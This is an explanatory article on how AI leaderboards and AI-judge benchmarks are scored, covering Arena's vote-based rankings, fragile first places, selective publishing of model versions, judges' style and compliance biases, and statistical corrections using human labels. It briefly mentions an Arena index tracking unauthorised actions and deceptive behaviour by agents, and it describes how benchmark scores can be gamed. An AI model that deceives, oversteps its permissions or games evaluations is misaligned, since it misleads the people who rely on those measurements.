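The best-known leaderboard based on human votes began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The company's published code, Arena-Rank, fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes.

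The ranking has commercial weight. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major lab uses it, and by June 2026 the company's paid evaluation service was earning $100 million a year. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, gives the text leaderboard for 16–22 November 2026. These are some of the entries:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
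|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 | 1482 ± 5 | 34,708 |

On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win a share of

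$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of their contests, with a tie counting as half a win. The leader's seven-point advantage over second place amounts to 51%. Its 45-point advantage over GLM 5.3 amounts to 56%, so even the model in 30th place should win about 44% of its contests with the leader.

Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above its lower limit. Gemini 4 Neon's interval runs from 1504 to 1522. No other model's interval lies entirely above this one, so Neon could be first. But the other nine models in the top ten have upper limits above 1504, so it could be tenth or lower.

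These intervals account for chance in the votes, but not for what the voters were judging. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 showed no improvement on the text leaderboard, scoring 1504, 1503 and 1503, but Fable 5.2 came first on Arena's separate leaderboard for agents by more than eight percentage points. A model's text score is therefore of little help in choosing one for long tasks. Arena keeps adding other measures, and its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists an index from October that tracks unauthorised actions and deceptive behaviour by agents.

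### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first on each of several leaderboards. Trying every possible subset of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model again to confirm that the order had changed. Their search can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect, but every reversal they report does occur when the votes they identified are removed.

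| Data | Source of the verdicts | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model; the two models were ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have extra influence because a Bradley-Terry fit adjusts a model's score in proportion to how unexpected the result was.

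The result mostly means that the two versions were almost tied. The basketball data support this reading, because first place there was nearly as fragile as on Chatbot Arena, even though game scores don't depend on anyone's taste. First place was not consistently more or less fragile with AI judges than with human voters.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, but its small size may explain much of the difference. In a head-to-head contest with $n$ votes, a lead becomes statistically significant at about $2\sqrt{n}$ votes. That is 116 votes (3.5%) in a contest with 3,355 votes, but 479 votes (0.8%) in one with 57,477. Equally significant leads therefore look more fragile in larger datasets when they are expressed as a percentage of the votes.

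Even so, the test is a useful addition to ordinary intervals. In some datasets, one model was the clear leader according to its interval but lost that status after a small number of votes were removed. Someone who wants to change a ranking can also add votes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

### Choosing which version to publish

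A developer can raise its leaderboard score by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they rejected. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

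The practice is like best-of-n, but it selects among whole models instead of answers. Each measured score depends on both the model's real standing and luck, and the highest score probably includes good luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

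The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this difference arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

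Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. On the November 2026 leaderboard, a model with about 4,300 votes had an interval of ±10. With 3,000 votes the interval would be about ±12, or a standard error of six points. The best of 50 identical versions should beat its true score by 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. Even an 11-point gain would have moved GLM 5.3 from 30th place past the model in 18th.

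But real versions differ, and the highest-scoring one is also likely to be the one whose style voters like best. New votes remove the luck from its score but not this advantage. Arena considers it a benefit that its votes help developers find their best models. Whether this is a benefit depends on what voters reward, since the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had also liked it.

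The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's response did not address the incentive for developers to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best. Arena said it would mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct for lucky early votes that may have raised the chosen version's score, but readers still can't see the scores of the rejected versions.

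Access to users' prompts may help developers too. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much among human voters. The result is still good evidence that a model's score on a judge-scored benchmark can double without a similar improvement elsewhere.

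### Style in judge-scored benchmarks

When a single AI judge decides every comparison, its preferences directly affect the final score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2024) found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and separate measures of world knowledge, safety and instruction following. The judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

The benchmark could still be valid despite the missing correlation, since a benchmark of helpful conversation need not measure knowledge. The judges' tendency to overlook factual errors is harder to justify. It is also consistent with the experiment in which Tripathi and colleagues moved weak models up a ranking by making their answers more assertive. Newer models have since replaced the judges in both studies and may be less easily influenced.

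One response is to estimate the effect of style and remove it. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, did this for answer length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. With a single style feature $s$, the adjusted Bradley-Terry model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,(s_A - s_B)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's score after the adjustment, and $\beta$ measures how strongly voters favour the feature. For example, if model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, the total gap between them is 0.41. If A's answers are always one unit longer and the fit across all models gives a $\beta$ of 0.4, length accounts for almost the whole gap, and the two models get nearly equal adjusted scores. On hard prompts in August 2024, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B up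 to third.

The same adjustment for length and formatting works for an AI judge's verdicts, but it can correct too much. A longer answer may be better because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, and the adjustment then takes away credit the model deserved. It can also correct too little, because it covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. A count of words and headings would miss an assertive tone, for example. Arena later added a separate "sentiment control" after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive.

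### Prompts on which people split

A benchmark can also reward one side of a question people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge the instructions used in Arena-Hard and had it compare answers from their two datasets. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

| Human verdict on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Any split | 73.8% | 57.3% |
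| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The judge was at least as decisive on pairs where people held strong and opposite preferences as on pairs where they agreed. Its choices on the split pairs favoured some kinds of answer over others, which can skew a win rate. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

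The judge also preferred some refusals to others. Refusals that plainly said the model could not help lost 71% of their contests with other refusals. Those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77%, and those that criticised the user's request or values won 65%. A developer training a model to do well on such a benchmark would therefore have a reason to make its refusals more preachy.

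Answers that asked a clarifying question also did badly. On ambiguous prompts, they got an average rating of 6.94 out of 10, while answers that covered several interpretations got 8.48.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in WildBench, which takes its prompts from real conversations. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark, and read them. On 21, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. On six other prompts, a model asked for clarification, and the judge ruled against it on five of them.

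The 21 prompts make up about 2% of the benchmark, so refusing all of them might lower a model's win rate by two percentage points. That matters only in a close contest, but the effect could be larger because the researchers didn't check 95% of the prompts. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. Reporting the results on those prompts separately would keep more information, since readers may want to know which models refuse.

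### Correcting a judge's win rate

A sample of human labels can show in which direction a judge errs. Suppose the judge matches people on 85% of the pairs they give to model A, but only 70% of those they give to model B. If people would give A a share $p$ of all pairs, the judge will give it

$$0.85\,p + 0.30\,(1-p) = 0.30 + 0.55\,p.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed win rate} - 0.30}{0.55}.$$

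An observed win rate of 60% for A corrects to about 55%, but an observed 53% corrects to about 42%, which reverses the result. With this judge, A needs an observed 57.5% to tie. This can't be seen from the overall agreement rate of about 78%, which doesn't show which model the errors favour.

The correction makes the result less certain. Dividing by 0.55 multiplies any chance error in the observed win rate by 1.8, and the two agreement rates are themselves only estimates. If the judge compared 1,000 pairs, and the agreement rates come from 100 pairs that people gave to A and 100 that they gave to B, the standard error of the corrected 55% is

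$$\frac{1}{0.55}\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + 0.55^2 \times \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100} + 0.45^2 \times \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.059.$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 43% to 66%. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given an interval of 57% to 63%. The corrected 42% has an interval of 30% to 54%, so the data don't firmly establish that reversal either. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample, and even an unlimited number of AI judgements would narrow the first interval only from ±12 points to ±10.

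The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often on the new models' answers as on those in the human sample. Suppose A is a new model with a more confident style, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of the pairs where they prefer A but only 55% of the pairs where they prefer B. The same observed win rate of 60% would then correspond to a true win rate of (0.60 − 0.45)/0.50, or 30%. Self-preference could have a similar effect if A is related to the judge.

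Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this kind of loss of agreement "judge drift". It can happen to an unchanged judge because the cases it sees have changed. For judges that rated customer-service chatbots on bias, toxicity and personalisation, they found that revising the judge's prompt in light of new human scores could restore agreement, though no method or schedule for revising it worked best everywhere. A developer who wants to correct a win rate should therefore have people label some of the new model's answers.

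### How many human labels a judge can save

Once people have labelled a random sample of the new pairs, those labels give a win rate by themselves. In the example above, 200 of them would put A's win rate within seven points, a narrower margin than the ±12 from the correction. The AI judge can still help, through a method from 2023 called prediction-powered inference. In one version, the estimate is

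$$\hat p = H - \lambda\,(J_{\text{labelled}} - J_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $H$ is the share of labelled pairs that people gave to A, and the two $J$ terms are the shares that the judge gave to A on the labelled pairs and on the rest.

Suppose people prefer A in 54% of the 200 labelled pairs, while the judge prefers A in 58% of those pairs and 61% of the other 800. The labelled pairs seem to have been slightly unfavourable to A, so with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.45, the method raises A's estimated win rate by 1.4 points to 55.4%. If the judge favours A by the same amount on all pairs, that bias cancels out because the method subtracts one $J$ term from the other. The method doesn't use error rates from older models, but it needs people to label a random sample of the pairs.

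The best weight for the judge depends on how well it agrees with human labels. Here the best weight is about 0.45, which reduces the margin of error from ±6.9 points to ±6.0, the same reduction that 67 more human labels would give. Giving the judge full weight would widen the margin to ±7.3, slightly worse than not using the judge at all.

Unlimited AI judgements, weighted optimally, reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If people prefer each of the two models equally often, and the judge agrees with them on a fraction $q$ of pairs regardless of which model they prefer, then $\rho = 2q - 1$.

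| Judge matches people on | Human labels saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 70% of pairs | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

Florian Dorner and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2024. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge marks 90% of its answers correctly. If the judge catches every wrong answer, all of its errors are right answers it rejected, so half of its rejections are false alarms. In this best case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 44%.

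Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were even smaller in practice. Their limit matters most for the strongest new models, since a developer may have no better model to use as the judge. A judge can save more when it is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates.

### When several verdicts are defensible

The corrections above treat the human label as the right answer. In a 2025 paper on validating AI judges, Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater may consider more than one rating reasonable but still have to pick one. If people and AI judges choose differently in such cases, the worse judge can score higher on the usual agreement rate.

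For example, two judges might mark 100 answers as helpful or unhelpful. Only one verdict is defensible for 60 of the answers. Either verdict is defensible for the other 40, but people who must choose one say "helpful".

| | Matches people on the 60 clear answers | Matches people on the 40 open answers | Agreement with people | Defensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
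| Judge 2 | 45 | 40 | 85% | 85% |

A developer who looked only at agreement would choose Judge 2, although it made 15 real mistakes and Judge 1 made none. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every rating they consider defensible. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected. The two approaches should usually agree when few answers are open to interpretation.

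A win rate can be misleading even when every verdict behind it is defensible. Suppose people clearly prefer model A's response in 35 of 100 pairs and model B's in another 35, and either verdict is defensible in the remaining 30. A judge that prefers A's style could give A all 30 and report a 65% win rate for A, while a judge that prefers B's style could report 35%. Reporting the whole range, from 35% to 65%, would be fairer because it would show that the winner depends on the judge's taste.

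### Checking a reported result

A developer might use an AI judge to compare a new model with an old one on 500 prompts, and report that the new model won 200, lost 140 and tied 160. Its win rate is 56% if a tie counts as half a win, 59% if ties are excluded, and 40% if ties count as losses. Readers can't compare any of these figures with another model's until both developers have explained how they handled ties.

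The ties can also show how often the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers. If the judge saw every pair in both orders and the developer recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed, this happened in 32% of pairs. If the judge saw only one order, the ties would not reveal this bias. A judge that picks the first answer regardless of quality on 10% of pairs would give a model that always came first a 55% win rate against an equally good model.

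A new model's win in pairwise comparisons is more convincing if it also wins when the judge rates each answer separately and when an unrelated judge makes the comparisons. Failing to win on ratings is weaker evidence against the result, since ratings often produce ties where comparisons show a real difference. Human labels on some of the same prompts are better evidence than a third judge, since unrelated judges can share a bias. The judge's rate of agreement with humans on a different benchmark is a poor substitute for these labels, particularly if the models there differed more in quality.

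Finally, a reader should check which sources of uncertainty the margin of error includes. With 500 prompts, the usual margin around 56% is about four points, which leaves the new model ahead. But that margin accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. In the earlier example, including uncertainty about the judge's accuracy made the margin about four times as wide. A similar increase here would make it unclear which model is better.
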